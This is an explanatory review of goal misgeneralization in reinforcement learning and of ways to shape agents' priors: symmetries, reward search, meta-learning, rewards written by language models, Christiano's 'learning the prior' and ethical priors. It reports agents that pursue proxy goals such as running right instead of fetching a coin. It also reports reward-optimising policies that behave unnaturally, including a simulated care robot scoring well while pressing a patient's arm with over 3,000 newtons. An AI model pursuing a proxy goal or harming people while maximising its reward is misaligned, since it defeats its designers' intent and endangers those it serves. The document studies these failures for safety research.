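The same ambiguity can affect goals. Suppose the designer subtracts 5 points whenever the delivery robot hurts people. In the training town, the quick route through the crowded arcade is now worth 5 points and the slow route 6, so the robot learns to take the slow route. But the arcade is also the only street with a roof, so the robot may have learned either to avoid hurting people or to avoid roofs.

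| Situation | Points for a robot that avoids hurting people | Points for a robot that avoids roofs |
|---|---|---|
| Training town, where the quick route runs through a crowded arcade | 6 | 6 |
| New town, where the quick route crosses a crowded open square | 6 | 5 |
| New town, where the quick route runs through an empty covered passage | 10 | 6 |

The robot that avoids roofs does badly even on the written reward once it leaves the training town. The reward was correct throughout, so this failure is not reward hacking.

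More practice in the same town would not help. In Bayes' rule, the odds between two goals after some experience D are

P(people | D) / P(roofs | D) = [P(D | people) / P(D | roofs)] × [P(people) / P(roofs)]

Both goals lead to the same trips, so the first ratio on the right is 1. If the network's biases favoured roofs by 9 to 1 at the start, perhaps because a roof is easy to see on camera, the odds are still 9 to 1 after a million trips. A few trips past an outdoor crowd would begin to change them.

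*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result without assuming that the agent is Bayesian. If two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation but diverge substantially elsewhere, there is a capable agent that performs perfectly in training and then pursues the wrong goal. The proof shows only that such an agent exists. How likely training is to produce it depends on the learner's biases.

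### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated this problem experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the platform game CoinRun, a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the far right, and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. They missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so it may have had some influence.

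The 100,000 levels varied in almost everything except the coin's position. When the experimenters placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, agents were far more likely to go and get it.

The agents' algorithm, PPO, trains a policy together with a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Langosco and colleagues found that the policy and the critic had learned different wrong goals, although both had trained on the same levels and rewards. The critic had learned to value the wall that ends the level, and gave its highest estimates there whether or not a coin was present. The policy had instead learned to move right, so when the experimenters made the wall passable, the agents ran straight through it in all 114 cases where they reached it.

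In another experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they were then offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, they chose the gem 89% of the time, though nothing in their training had favoured colour over shape.

Agents can also learn to pursue a means instead of the goal. In a third game, they earned rewards only for opening chests, which required keys, and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt substitute goals like this when they are simpler than the real goal or come up more often.

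### How training history shapes goals

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied whether such mistakes are predictable. They trained 12 agents in small mazes, and each learned to find one of 12 objects, which combined three colours with four shapes. Copies of each agent then trained on one of eight further objects, bringing the total to 108 agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

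Brown and Young then placed every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used 24 objects, including some with a new colour or shape, and tested all 276 pairs 100 times each. To check whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score for each agent, with larger gaps between scores meaning stronger preferences. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the agent's favourite in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between in training.

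Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects. Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training raises the values of the goal's features until their total reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 1 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red ring gives red 0.5 and the ring shape 0.5. If the agent then trains on a red cross, the cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red, so training adds only another 0.5. Red rises to 0.75 and the cross shape to 0.25, while the ring shape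 stays at 0.5. This agent would prefer a blue ring to a blue cross, although its latest training rewarded only a cross.

In the fitted model, features differ in strength and affect one another. The cross has a strength of 8.9, red 4.5 and black, also the colour of the maze walls, 1.6. The model uses the same 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents, some of which trained with a distracting second object in the maze. It predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases, or 79.03% when Brown and Young left out episodes in which the agent reached neither object. It did almost as well on training histories left out of the fitting. A version based on only the last stage of training reached 77.28% on the first measure. A version without the order of the stages reached 87.10%, so order made little difference overall.

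The experiment used one type of network, one algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. Its results are also hard to generalise into a rule about which features a network will favour. Langosco and colleagues' maze agents chose objects by colour, while Brown and Young's chose mostly by shape, although both groups used convolutional networks and PPO. A designer would probably have to test the particular network and objects.

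### Built-in symmetries

The biases in these experiments came with the network. Designers have also built in biases deliberately, most successfully to preserve skill. One example is symmetry, which is a change that leaves the problem essentially the same. If someone rotates a street map by 90 degrees and rotates the robot's moves with it, the best route is still the best. The designer can build this into the policy by requiring

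π(g·s) = g·π(s)

where g is the rotation, s the situation and π the policy. Such a policy is called equivariant. A robot that has learned to reach a customer to the north can then reach one to the east without any practice, provided that the streets really are the same after rotation.

Symmetry also reduces how much there is to learn. A town with 400 junctions and four possible moves at each has 1,600 combinations of junction and move. Treating combinations that are rotations of one another as the same leaves about 400. According to *Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances* (2025), this smaller number replaces the full one in a standard upper bound on an agent's regret. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar reduction in the number of training episodes an agent needs.

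*SymmGrid* (2026) lists earlier robotics studies in which symmetry cut the experience needed by a factor of 3 to 13. These studies measured learning speed, but they are also indirect evidence of generalisation, because the reduction comes from applying what the agent learns in one orientation to the others.

But few real towns are perfectly symmetrical. Suppose four streets are rotations of one another, but a wall blocks one of them. The open streets are worth 8 points each and the blocked one is worth 0. A policy that must treat them alike can learn only their average value, 6, so it undervalues each open street by 2 points and overvalues the blocked one by 6.

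This kind of error can spread, because the value of each situation depends on the situations that follow. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) prove in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* that if the largest single-step error is δ, the estimated values can be wrong by up to δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With δ = 6 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 60 points. They also found that a strictly equivariant policy could fail to learn in a simple grid world.

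Chang and colleagues' method applies symmetry only where it holds. The agent trains two networks to predict what will happen next, one with the symmetry built in and one without it. Where their predictions disagree strongly, the agent uses an unconstrained policy. They report that this method performed better than both strict symmetry and methods that relax symmetry everywhere, on grid-world, walking and object-handling tasks.

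### What a network learns to ignore

Choosing a training algorithm also introduces a bias. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) compared DQN, which learns the value of each action, with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. They trained the same network layout with each algorithm until it could solve a labyrinth, then measured how similarly the network responded to different places.

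The DQN network responded similarly to places with the same role in the labyrinth, such as mirror-image junctions at equal distances from the goal, even if the best move was left at one and right at the other. The PPO network responded similarly to places where the same move was best. To find out why, the experimenters trained another network with a third algorithm, which learns values as DQN does but collects its experience as PPO does. This network resembled DQN's, so the difference seems to come from what the algorithm learns to estimate.

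Ignoring mirror-image differences might help an agent in another symmetrical game. Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one of three Atari games for 10 million steps, then on another. They compared these agents' scores with those of agents trained only on the second game, averaging over three runs.

| First game, then second game | DQN without and with the first game | PPO without and with the first game |
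|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, then Breakout | 4.15, 5.45 | 5.13, 5.06 |
| Pong, then Breakout | 4.15, 4.90 | 5.13, 4.73 |
| Breakout, then Pong | 11.78, 12.69 | 2.12, −1.67 |
| Space Invaders, then Pong | 11.78, 5.89 | 2.12, −2.05 |
| Breakout, then Space Invaders | 19.27, 19.29 | 15.72, 15.17 |
| Pong, then Space Invaders | 19.27, 20.17 | 15.72, 16.82 |

Training on another game first usually helped DQN slightly and usually hurt PPO. DQN's large drop came when it moved from Space Invaders to Pong, which are symmetric in different directions. That difference can't fully explain the drop, because moving from Breakout to Pong involves the same change and DQN's score rose a little.

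The agents kept learning in the second game, so this experiment measured how much their earlier training helped them learn it, not how well they played it immediately. Halvagal and colleagues describe the link between what a network ignores and how well it transfers as a correlation. They suggest training PPO to ignore the same differences as DQN to see whether PPO then transfers better.

### When the simple goal is the wrong one

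A preference for simplicity can help an agent master a task and still give it the wrong goal. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, consider two solutions that a network might learn. One is simple but differs from what the designer intended. The other is more complex, does what the designer intended and fits the training data slightly better. With n training examples, Bayesian updating favours the simple solution roughly as long as

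n / ln n < Δλ / Δℓ

Here Δℓ is how much better the complex solution fits an average example, and Δλ is its extra complexity. The advantage in fit adds up over all n examples, while the penalty for complexity grows only with ln n, so enough data will favour the complex solution.

Suppose the robot that avoids roofs has the simpler goal. Outdoor crowds appear on 2% of training trips, and on those trips its goal fits worse by 0.5, so Δℓ = 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. If Δλ is 2, the ratio on the right is 200, and the simple goal remains favoured until about 1,460 trips. If outdoor crowds were ten times rarer, it would remain favoured until about 19,800 trips. If they never appeared, Δℓ would be zero and the simple goal would remain favoured after any number of trips.

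Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity matters for human values because values involve many exceptions and subtle distinctions, so a shortcut that works on most training examples may be much simpler than the values themselves. But the intended goal can also be the simpler one. "Avoid people" may be simpler than a long list of places to avoid, in which case a preference for simplicity would help.

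The formula describes Bayesian updating, which ordinary training only approximates. As evidence that the two can behave alike, the paper cites an experiment in which small networks first approached a simpler solution that generalised, then settled on a more complex one that memorised the training examples. The paper includes no experiment on moral goals.

### Varied training in place of a built-in bias

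A designer can provide training data that distinguishes the goals instead of giving the learner a better bias. The CoinRun agents improved greatly without any new prior when just 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. This fits Sutton's preference for general methods over built-in knowledge.

A little variety isn't always enough. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, agents learned to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the experimenters instead placed the cheese randomly within a region near that corner, agents still used location as a guide until the region was quite large.

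Informative situations may also be too rare to affect ordinary training. If the wrong goal loses 10 points in one level out of 1,000, it lowers the average score by only 0.01. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training the agent to minimise its worst expected regret instead of maximising its average score. In that one level, the regret is the full 10 points. Training methods based on this idea look for levels with high regret and give the agent more practice on them.

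Such a method can only find situations that the simulator can produce. If every simulated crowd is under a roof, the search will never find one in an open square. The reward also has to be correct in the situations the search finds. Where no such reward exists, people can supply judgements instead. For example, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes learning what the agent should achieve separately from how to achieve it.

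### Which priors help with which problem

The evidence is strongest for using symmetry to preserve skill, which both proofs and experiments support where the symmetry holds. Symmetry is unlikely to determine which goal an agent learns, because avoiding people and avoiding roofs are still different goals after the map is rotated, and both still earn the same reward in the training town.

Researchers have tested few deliberately chosen priors for their effect on goals. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses decision trees, which choose actions through a readable series of if-then tests. In a case study, an agent trained on a grid where the goal and the lava never moved. It solved that grid without learning to look for the goal, and people could see this in the tree's rules. The thesis also cites earlier work in which readable tree policies helped reduce goal misgeneralisation.

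*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that an agent would misgeneralise less, in both skill and goals, if it could recognise and reject targets it cannot reach. This claim comes from a discussion rather than an experiment on goals. Rejecting unreachable targets would also miss many wrong goals, because the agent can reach them. The delivery robot, for example, can drive through a crowded square.

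How well a hard constraint protects people depends on how the designer describes the danger. A ban on entering covered arcades wouldn't protect anyone in the square. A ban on hitting people would work there, but only if the robot could recognise people and predict its own movements.

If an agent's training is consistent with both avoiding people and avoiding roofs, an ethical prior would need to favour avoiding people. Experimenters could test such a prior by training agents with and without it in the same town, where both rules fit, and then moving the crowds outdoors. None of the experiments described here includes that comparison, although some researchers have trained agents with moral rewards in one game and tested them in others.

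## How priors are written, evolved or learned

A designer who wants the delivery robot to avoid people, not just roofs, has to express that preference in a form a learner can use. There are four main ways to produce such a prior: write it by hand as rules, run an automated search for it, train a network on many examples drawn from it, or ask a language model for it. The choice affects who decides what the prior contains and how much of it anyone can check before training starts.

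### Rules written by hand

In *Reinforcement Learning with Physics-Informed Symbolic Program Priors for Zero-Shot Wireless Indoor Navigation*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2025) built three facts about radio waves into a simulated robot that has to find a transmitter at an unknown position in an unfamiliar building. The robot has a camera, motion sensors and antennas that measure the strength and direction of incoming signals.

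A radio wave sent back the way it came would follow the same path. The strongest signal has usually bounced off the fewest surfaces, and its path goes around the walls. The program therefore sets a waypoint 2.5 metres away, in the direction the strongest signal comes from, and the robot drives there.

This rule works less well where every signal has bounced more than once. There, a neural network chooses among 36 directions, and the other two facts guide its training. One is that the signal gets stronger closer to the transmitter. If the last move strengthened the signal, the program allows only directions within 10 degrees of that move. If the move weakened the signal, the program allows only directions within 10 degrees of the opposite direction. When the network picks any other direction, the program replaces it with a random allowed one. The other fact is that the number of bounces should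 never rise along a good route, so the program ends a training attempt when its estimate of that number goes up.

When the program substitutes a direction, the network receives a penalty for a choice it didn't make. To correct for this, the program multiplies the penalty by the number of allowed directions and by the network's probability of choosing the substitute. With three allowed directions and a probability of 0.1, the penalty is multiplied by 0.3.

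Li and colleagues trained the robot on 15 building maps, one after another, and compared it with a network that had no such rules. With the rules, computing time was 27% lower on the first map (20.4 hours instead of 27.7) and 83% lower on the last (3.9 hours instead of 23.2). Some of the difference may come from the training schedule, because the network without rules was also trained again on earlier maps so that it would not forget them.

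The robot then had to find transmitters on six new maps without further training. From the hardest starting positions, it took 2.60 times as many actions as the shortest route. A robot that used only the first rule, and explored at random where that rule was unreliable, took 3.83 times as many. Removing the signal-strength rule from the full system raised the figure to 4.62, and removing the rule about bounces raised it to 3.90. When the transmitter was in direct line of sight, the robot with only the first rule did as well as the full system.

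With this method, the engineers choose the three rules, and anyone who knows the programming language can read them before training starts. They can't read the networks that supply the rules with information. Errors can occur because a rule is false in some buildings or because a correct rule receives a wrong estimate. For example, if the robot overestimates the number of bounces, the program will end a good attempt early.

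### Searching for a reward

Some designers can recognise a good result without knowing which prior would produce it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, dealt with this by separating the reward an agent learns from and the score its designer cares about, which they called fitness. For a given agent, the optimal reward is

r* = the reward r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of everything the agent does while learning from r, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over a chosen range of environments. Mistakes the agent makes while learning also count against r. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, call the designer's choice of r the optimal reward problem.

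In the 2009 experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms. One corner had food and another had water, and the corners changed from one lifetime to the next. After eating, the agent was not hungry for one step, and each such step added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to its fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step, so one drink lasted about ten steps on average.

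The rewards depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. Singh, Lewis and Barto tried 3,240 ways of assigning numbers between −1 and 1 to the four combinations. These were the best:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the top row mattered most. In that row, thirst lowers the reward by a further 0.04, although water adds nothing to fitness. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward penalized thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. Some other rewards made quenching thirst so attractive that the agents spent far less time thirsty but had lower fitness.

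With unlimited time, an agent rewarded only for eating could work out that it needs to drink first. A penalty for thirst presumably helps because the agent learns this sooner. Sorg, Singh and Lewis claim more generally, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, that well-designed internal rewards can improve the performance of limited agents. Similarly, a delivery robot might make more deliveries in its first month if its designer also penalised it slightly for a low battery.

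The search takes a lot of computation. One lifetime for each of the 3,240 rewards takes 243 million steps, and the experimenters ran many lifetimes with different learning settings. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* describes a search that takes less computation because it evolves reward formulas instead of trying every one. The paper suggests that searching for a reward is most useful when environments vary or change over time, or when the agent has a short life. Designers can also search over starting weights, as Midler and Vazquez did when they evolved networks that trained quickly.

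In all these searches, the designer chooses the fitness measure, the environments and the set of candidates, and the search selects the candidate that scores best. A person can easily read four numbers but not evolved starting weights. If the fitness measure leaves something out, the reward will probably leave it out too. A search scored on deliveries alone would find a penalty for hurting people only if hurting them reduced deliveries. A reward can also fit its original environments too closely. If thirst no longer stopped the agent from eating, the penalty for thirst would make it take pointless trips for water.

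### Absorbing a stated prior from examples

Some priors are easy to state but hard to compute with. In 2022 Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi described a Bayesian program that learns simple artificial languages from a handful of examples, using a prior that favours languages with short definitions. The program takes up to seven days to learn one language, and English is far too complex for it. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) tried to give a prior of this kind to a neural network, which computes much faster but normally needs more examples.

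They first defined a probability distribution over artificial languages, each of which is a set of strings, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. They built the languages from a few operations, such as joining, choosing between and repeating strings, and gave higher probability to languages that needed fewer operations. They could not reuse Yang and Piantadosi's distribution as it was, because a network would have learned little from most of its languages. Of 10,000 languages they drew from it, 94.4% contained only one string.

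Next, McCoy and Griffiths drew 25,000 languages from their own distribution and generated strings from each. The network then practised learning these languages one at a time, in a procedure called meta-learning. In its simplest form, each round has two steps:

θ′ = θ − a∇L₁(θ)

θ ← θ − b∇L₂(θ′)

θ stands for the network's starting weights, a and b are step sizes, and ∇ is the slope with respect to the weights. The first step trains a copy of the network on some strings from one language, where L₁ is its error in predicting the next symbol. The second step measures the copy's error L₂ on other strings from the same language, and adjusts the original weights so that a new copy would have done better. After thousands of rounds, the starting weights should suit any language that is likely under the distribution.

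On 56 new languages, this network learned from nearly as few examples as the Bayesian program, while an ordinary network needed about ten times as many. This network took at most two and a half minutes per language.

The prior helped only slightly with English. McCoy and Griffiths trained networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a network is choosing between at each point. The network with the prior reached 19.67, and an ordinary one reached 19.75. The prior helped more when a small network was trained on only 1/32 of the text, reducing perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. Large networks trained on very little text barely benefited, perhaps because they had too many weights to readjust from artificial languages to English.

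#### Whether the network absorbed the stated prior

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, doubt that such a network acquires a preference for simplicity. They repeated the procedure with a collection of 5,000 languages, favouring simple ones in some runs and complex ones in others, and found no clear difference in how well the networks learned afterwards.

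They also found that practice on a single language could help as much as practice on all 5,000, if that language required a useful skill such as counting. One such language consists of abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc and so on. A type of network that can't learn to count got no benefit from the procedure. Goodale and colleagues conclude that the networks acquire mechanisms such as counters, not the prior their designers wrote down. They inferred this from the networks' behaviour, without looking inside them for counters.

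*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) objects that McCoy and Griffiths's method only sets the starting weights and leaves the training objective unchanged. The delivery robot that started with careful couriers' weights had the same weakness, because further training pushed it back toward the arcade. McCoy and Griffiths trained the network on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the network's error on new strings gradually rose, most clearly for languages with a wide variety of strings.

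Well and colleagues also criticise the original test, which considered only the 25 most common strings in each language. In the language ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, a network trained on 1,000 strings got a perfect score on that test. But it could predict where a string should end only for strings with up to 38 repetitions of each letter, and training on 100,000 strings raised that limit only to 45. The Bayesian program had learned the actual rule, which works at any length.

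The network's starting weights are still a prior in the loose sense, since they make some languages easier for it to learn than others. But they may not contain the prior that the designers chose. People can inspect the whole stated prior, because one 21-kilobyte file generates all the practice languages, but they can't read what the network learned from it. A designer who used this method to teach "avoid people" could check every practice example and would still have to test whether the network had learned to avoid roofs instead.

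### Asking a language model

In *From Language to Drives*, Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026) use language models to turn a person's request into drives for a robot. Each drive is a formula for how urgently the robot needs to achieve a goal. Its value is zero when the robot has achieved the goal and grows as the robot gets further from it.

Three language models work in sequence. The first discusses the request with the user until the user confirms that the model has understood it. The second breaks the agreed purpose into missions and gives each a weight. The third writes a drive for every mission.

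In one task, the robot has to put a red apple on the right side of a table and a green apple on the left. The drive for placing the red apple is

max(0, 0.5 − x)

where x is the apple's position and 0.5 is the middle of the table. At x = 0.2 the drive is 0.3, and it falls to zero once the apple reaches the right half. A separate drive for holding the red apple is zero only when the gripper is closed and the hand is where the apple is. The green apple has two similar drives. The weights rise from 0.2 for picking up the red apple to 0.8 for placing the green one, which reflects the order of the steps.

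Because the formulas are short, a reader can find oddities in them. For example, the robot's hand can't be on both apples when they are on opposite sides of the table, so the four drives can't all be zero even when the robot has finished.

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tested the system with 45 vague requests covering three tasks. With a picture of the intended result, the user and the model took an average of three rounds of dialogue to agree on the purpose. Without a picture, they took an average of 4.5 and sometimes as many as 11. An expert then checked the drives. For the hardest task, stacking cylinders by size, 6 of 15 attempts failed, usually because the agreed description was still ambiguous. When the models processed an ambiguous description several times, they often wrote different drives, so the system could ask the user more questions when runs differ.

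The system was also tested on a robot that had to put a cylinder in a box, or press a button if the cylinder was out of reach. The robot consistently succeeded in three or four steps, close to the minimum. It was compared with a robot that only sought novelty, which is a weak baseline because novelty contains no information about the task.

#### How much the choice of reward matters

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives a better measure of how such rewards affect learning. In one example, a language model wrote eight reward programs to teach a simulated robot arm to press a button. All eight passed an automatic check, and each was then used to train a new policy for 1 million steps. The best program led to 89% success and the worst to 0%.

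The method in this example, Eureka, keeps the best program, shows the language model how training went and has it write improved versions. It still searches for an optimal reward of the kind Singh, Lewis and Barto defined, but it needs to test far fewer candidates because the language model proposes them. The only sure way to compare two rewards is still to train a policy with each.

The paper compared six such methods with equal amounts of training. It also tested 30 design variations and found that only four clearly helped. A new method built from simple choices scored about 0.2 higher than the method it started from on the four tasks used to develop it. It kept its advantage when those tasks were excluded.

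Higher scores did not always mean better behaviour. Two of the paper's authors watched videos of trained policies and rated how natural they looked. On tasks where a humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Methods that use a second AI model to judge behaviour from images could easily miss this problem, because force is hard to see.

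Users of these systems supply the aim, and the language model fills in the details from its training. People can read the formulas or code it writes, but the button-pressing example suggests that reading them isn't enough to predict what an agent will learn. Errors can come from a vague request, a bad formula or a flawed judge. The harm to the simulated patient also shows the danger of specifying what a robot should achieve without specifying how.

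### Searching for assumptions that people find plausible

In 2020 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a method called learning the prior. It combines automated search with human judgement, and aims to produce a prior that people can read but don't have to write themselves or study all the data to get.

The method addresses the problem of the robot that learned to avoid roofs. When an ordinary network is given a case unlike those it was trained on, its predictions depend on its own biases. Nobody chose those biases because they were true, and they may lead to conclusions that a well-informed person would reject.

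Christiano's method searches for a text Z, perhaps a few pages long, that contains background assumptions about the world. These might include rules for extrapolating trends or estimates of important quantities. The search looks for the Z with the highest value of

ln Prior(Z) + Σ ln P(y | x, Z)

Prior(Z) is how plausible people find the assumptions Z before seeing the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability they would give to the actual outcome y of case x if they assumed Z. The sum is over all past cases. Each person considers only one case at a time, so nobody has to read the whole dataset.

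Suppose the data come from the town where crowds gather only under the arcade's roof. One candidate for Z includes the assumption that robots hit people where there are crowds, and another includes the assumption that they do so where there are roofs. Both fit the town's collisions equally well, so the sum is the same for each. If people find the first assumption 1,000 times more plausible, the first candidate's total is higher by ln 1,000, or about 6.9, however many trips the data include. Someone who makes the first assumption will predict collisions in a crowded open square.

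Data can still outweigh people's first impressions. If the assumption about roofs fitted each trip better by 0.01, it would take the lead after about 690 trips.

The method still needs networks, because people can't answer millions of questions. A network learns to imitate people's answers, first to carry out the search and then to make predictions from the winning text, Z. For those predictions, it trains on people's answers to a random sample of the new cases, so the remaining cases are similar to the ones it trained on. Generalizing from old situations to new ones therefore depends on Z and human judgement rather than on the network's own biases.

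#### Why it remains hard

Christiano's proposal included no experiments, and he listed several obstacles to making it work. Searching through possible texts may be much harder than training a network directly on the data. If the method costs far more or predicts less well, developers will have little reason to use it.

The basic version also can't do better than a person who has read a few pages of notes. Someone who had spent years working with the data would probably predict more accurately, and so might an ordinary network. To do better, Z might have to be as long as a library, too long for anyone to read. Christiano suggests that another network could represent Z and supply passages on request. People would judge Z with the help of AI systems, for example by listening to two of them debate a prediction while citing short passages from it. The method would then depend on techniques such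 as debate, which have their own unsolved problems, and people could no longer inspect the whole prior.

Random sampling also guarantees only that average performance is good. Suppose a network trains on N human answers, then answers 10N further questions, with a 1/(10N) chance of giving a disastrous answer each time. It has about a 90% chance of getting through training without a disaster and about a 63% chance of causing at least one afterwards. Christiano accepts this and says that catching such rare failures requires additional methods.

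People's judgements can also introduce errors. If people wrongly judged the assumption about roofs to be more plausible, and both assumptions fitted the data equally well, the search would select the one about roofs.

Even a correct Z would only give the robot knowledge, so the robot would still need a reward or a constraint to keep it out of the crowded square.

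## Turning ethical principles into priors

A designer who wants the delivery robot to avoid hurting people in the square could try to build that moral principle in as a prior. *Embedding Ethical Priors into AI Systems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a detailed procedure for doing this. It compares an ethical prior to people's inborn moral intuitions, which guide learning and can change with experience.

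### From a principle to a number

Designers choose principles, turn them into numbers and build the numbers into the system. They then monitor the system's decisions and revise the numbers. The post's main examples of principles are respect for human life, avoiding harm and truthfulness.

For the second step, designers collect scenarios from court records, news reports, fiction and philosophy. Experts label them, for instance by rating respect for life from 1 to 5 or by marking an action as harmful or harmless. A network trained on the labels then scores new situations. The post also gives a probability that doesn't have to be learned from examples, which is a 0.1 chance that an action restricting someone's freedom of choice is allowed.

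The post describes priors as gentle guidance rather than rigid rules, but it also recommends a hard constraint that prohibits any action whose harm score exceeds a threshold. A score that measures only the probability of harm leaves out its severity. With a threshold of 5%, the robot could use a street where it had a 1% chance of killing someone, but not one where it had a 10% chance of bumping someone's elbow.

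For the third step, the post lists many options, including starting weights, invented training data, extra rewards, and a second network that looks for ethical faults in the main network's decisions. The author expects starting weights to be the easiest, because they require no change to the architecture or training algorithm. Designers would train a small network to predict the experts' scores, then copy its weights into the main network.

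The author considers the main network's continued ability to adjust these weights an advantage. But the robot that started at w = −4 could also adjust its weight, and reward pushed it back toward the arcade. The author suggests freezing the most important weights or repeating the original ethical examples during later training. Freezing would preserve a network's ability to detect harm, but the rest of the network could still learn to ignore the detector.

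The post proposes several experiments but doesn't report running any. The most detailed one would train two networks with the same architecture to spot harmful situations in footage from security cameras, drones or vehicles. One would start with random weights and the other with weights that favour noticing people and danger. If the second network spotted more harmful situations without raising more false alarms, the author would count that as evidence for the method.

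This experiment would test whether the prior helps a network recognise harm, not whether it makes an agent avoid causing it. The author says the ideas are conjectures and invites others to confirm or disprove them. *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)* (2025) has the related aim of building the structure of moral reasoning into a system's internal representations. It too offers a research agenda rather than solutions.

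### The value of life as an 80% prior

The post's fullest example is a network that learns to diagnose illnesses. Its designers believe that human life has value, so they prefer a false alarm to a missed fatal illness. They express this preference as a prior probability of 80% that a patient's illness is serious. To build in the prior, they invent patients with random symptoms, label 80% of them seriously ill, and train the network on them before it sees real patients. At diagnosis, the network combines what it has learned with the original prior. If it still misses too many serious illnesses, the designers strengthen the prior.

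Suppose that 2% of real patients are seriously ill, and that an abnormal blood test is five times as likely in these patients as in the others. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by five. With the true rate, the odds after an abnormal test are

5 × (0.02 / 0.98) = 0.102

which is a probability of about 9%. With the 80% prior they are

5 × (0.8 / 0.2) = 20

which is a probability of about 95%. The second answer is wrong. Only about 9 in 100 patients with an abnormal test are seriously ill, however much the designers value their lives.

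The designers can make the system cautious without changing the estimate. Suppose they consider a missed illness ten times as bad as a false alarm, and let p be the probability of serious illness. Not flagging the patient has an expected loss of 10p, and flagging has an expected loss of 1 − p. The system should therefore flag a patient when 10p is greater than 1 − p, which happens when p is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. The patient with the abnormal test is just above that threshold, at 9.3%.

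The table compares these methods for 1,000 patients, assuming the test is abnormal in half of those who are seriously ill and a tenth of the others. Each missed illness counts as a loss of 10 and each false alarm as a loss of 1.

| Method | Patients flagged | Illnesses missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate, flag above 1/2 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| True rate, flag above 1/11 | 108 | 10 | 98 | 198 |
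| 80% prior, flag above 1/2 | 1,000 | 0 | 980 | 980 |

With the 80% prior, the system assigns even a patient with a normal test a 69% probability of serious illness, so it flags everyone. By the designers' own standard, it performs far worse than a system that gives no extra weight to missed illnesses. The inflated estimate could also mislead doctors who use it for other decisions. They might order a scan at 9% but attempt a dangerous operation only above 50%, so an inflated estimate of 95% would lead them to operate.

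A distorted prior can sometimes lead to the right decision. Multiplying the prior odds by ten and flagging patients whose resulting probability of illness is above 1/2 selects the same patients as using the true odds and flagging above 1/11. Using the 80% prior therefore amounts to counting a missed illness as 196 times as bad as a false alarm, because its odds of 4 are 196 times the true odds. In a clinic where only 0.2% of patients were seriously ill, the same prior would make a missed illness count as 1,996 times as bad, so the implied value of a life would rise about tenfold just because the illness was rarer.

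An ordinary prior also loses influence as evidence accumulates. If the invented patients count as 1,000 cases, the estimated rate of serious illness falls from 80% to 2.8% after 100,000 real cases. A belief about illness should change this way, but a hospital has no reason to value lives less because it has treated more people. Reapplying the original prior at each diagnosis would preserve its influence, but the estimate would stay wrong.

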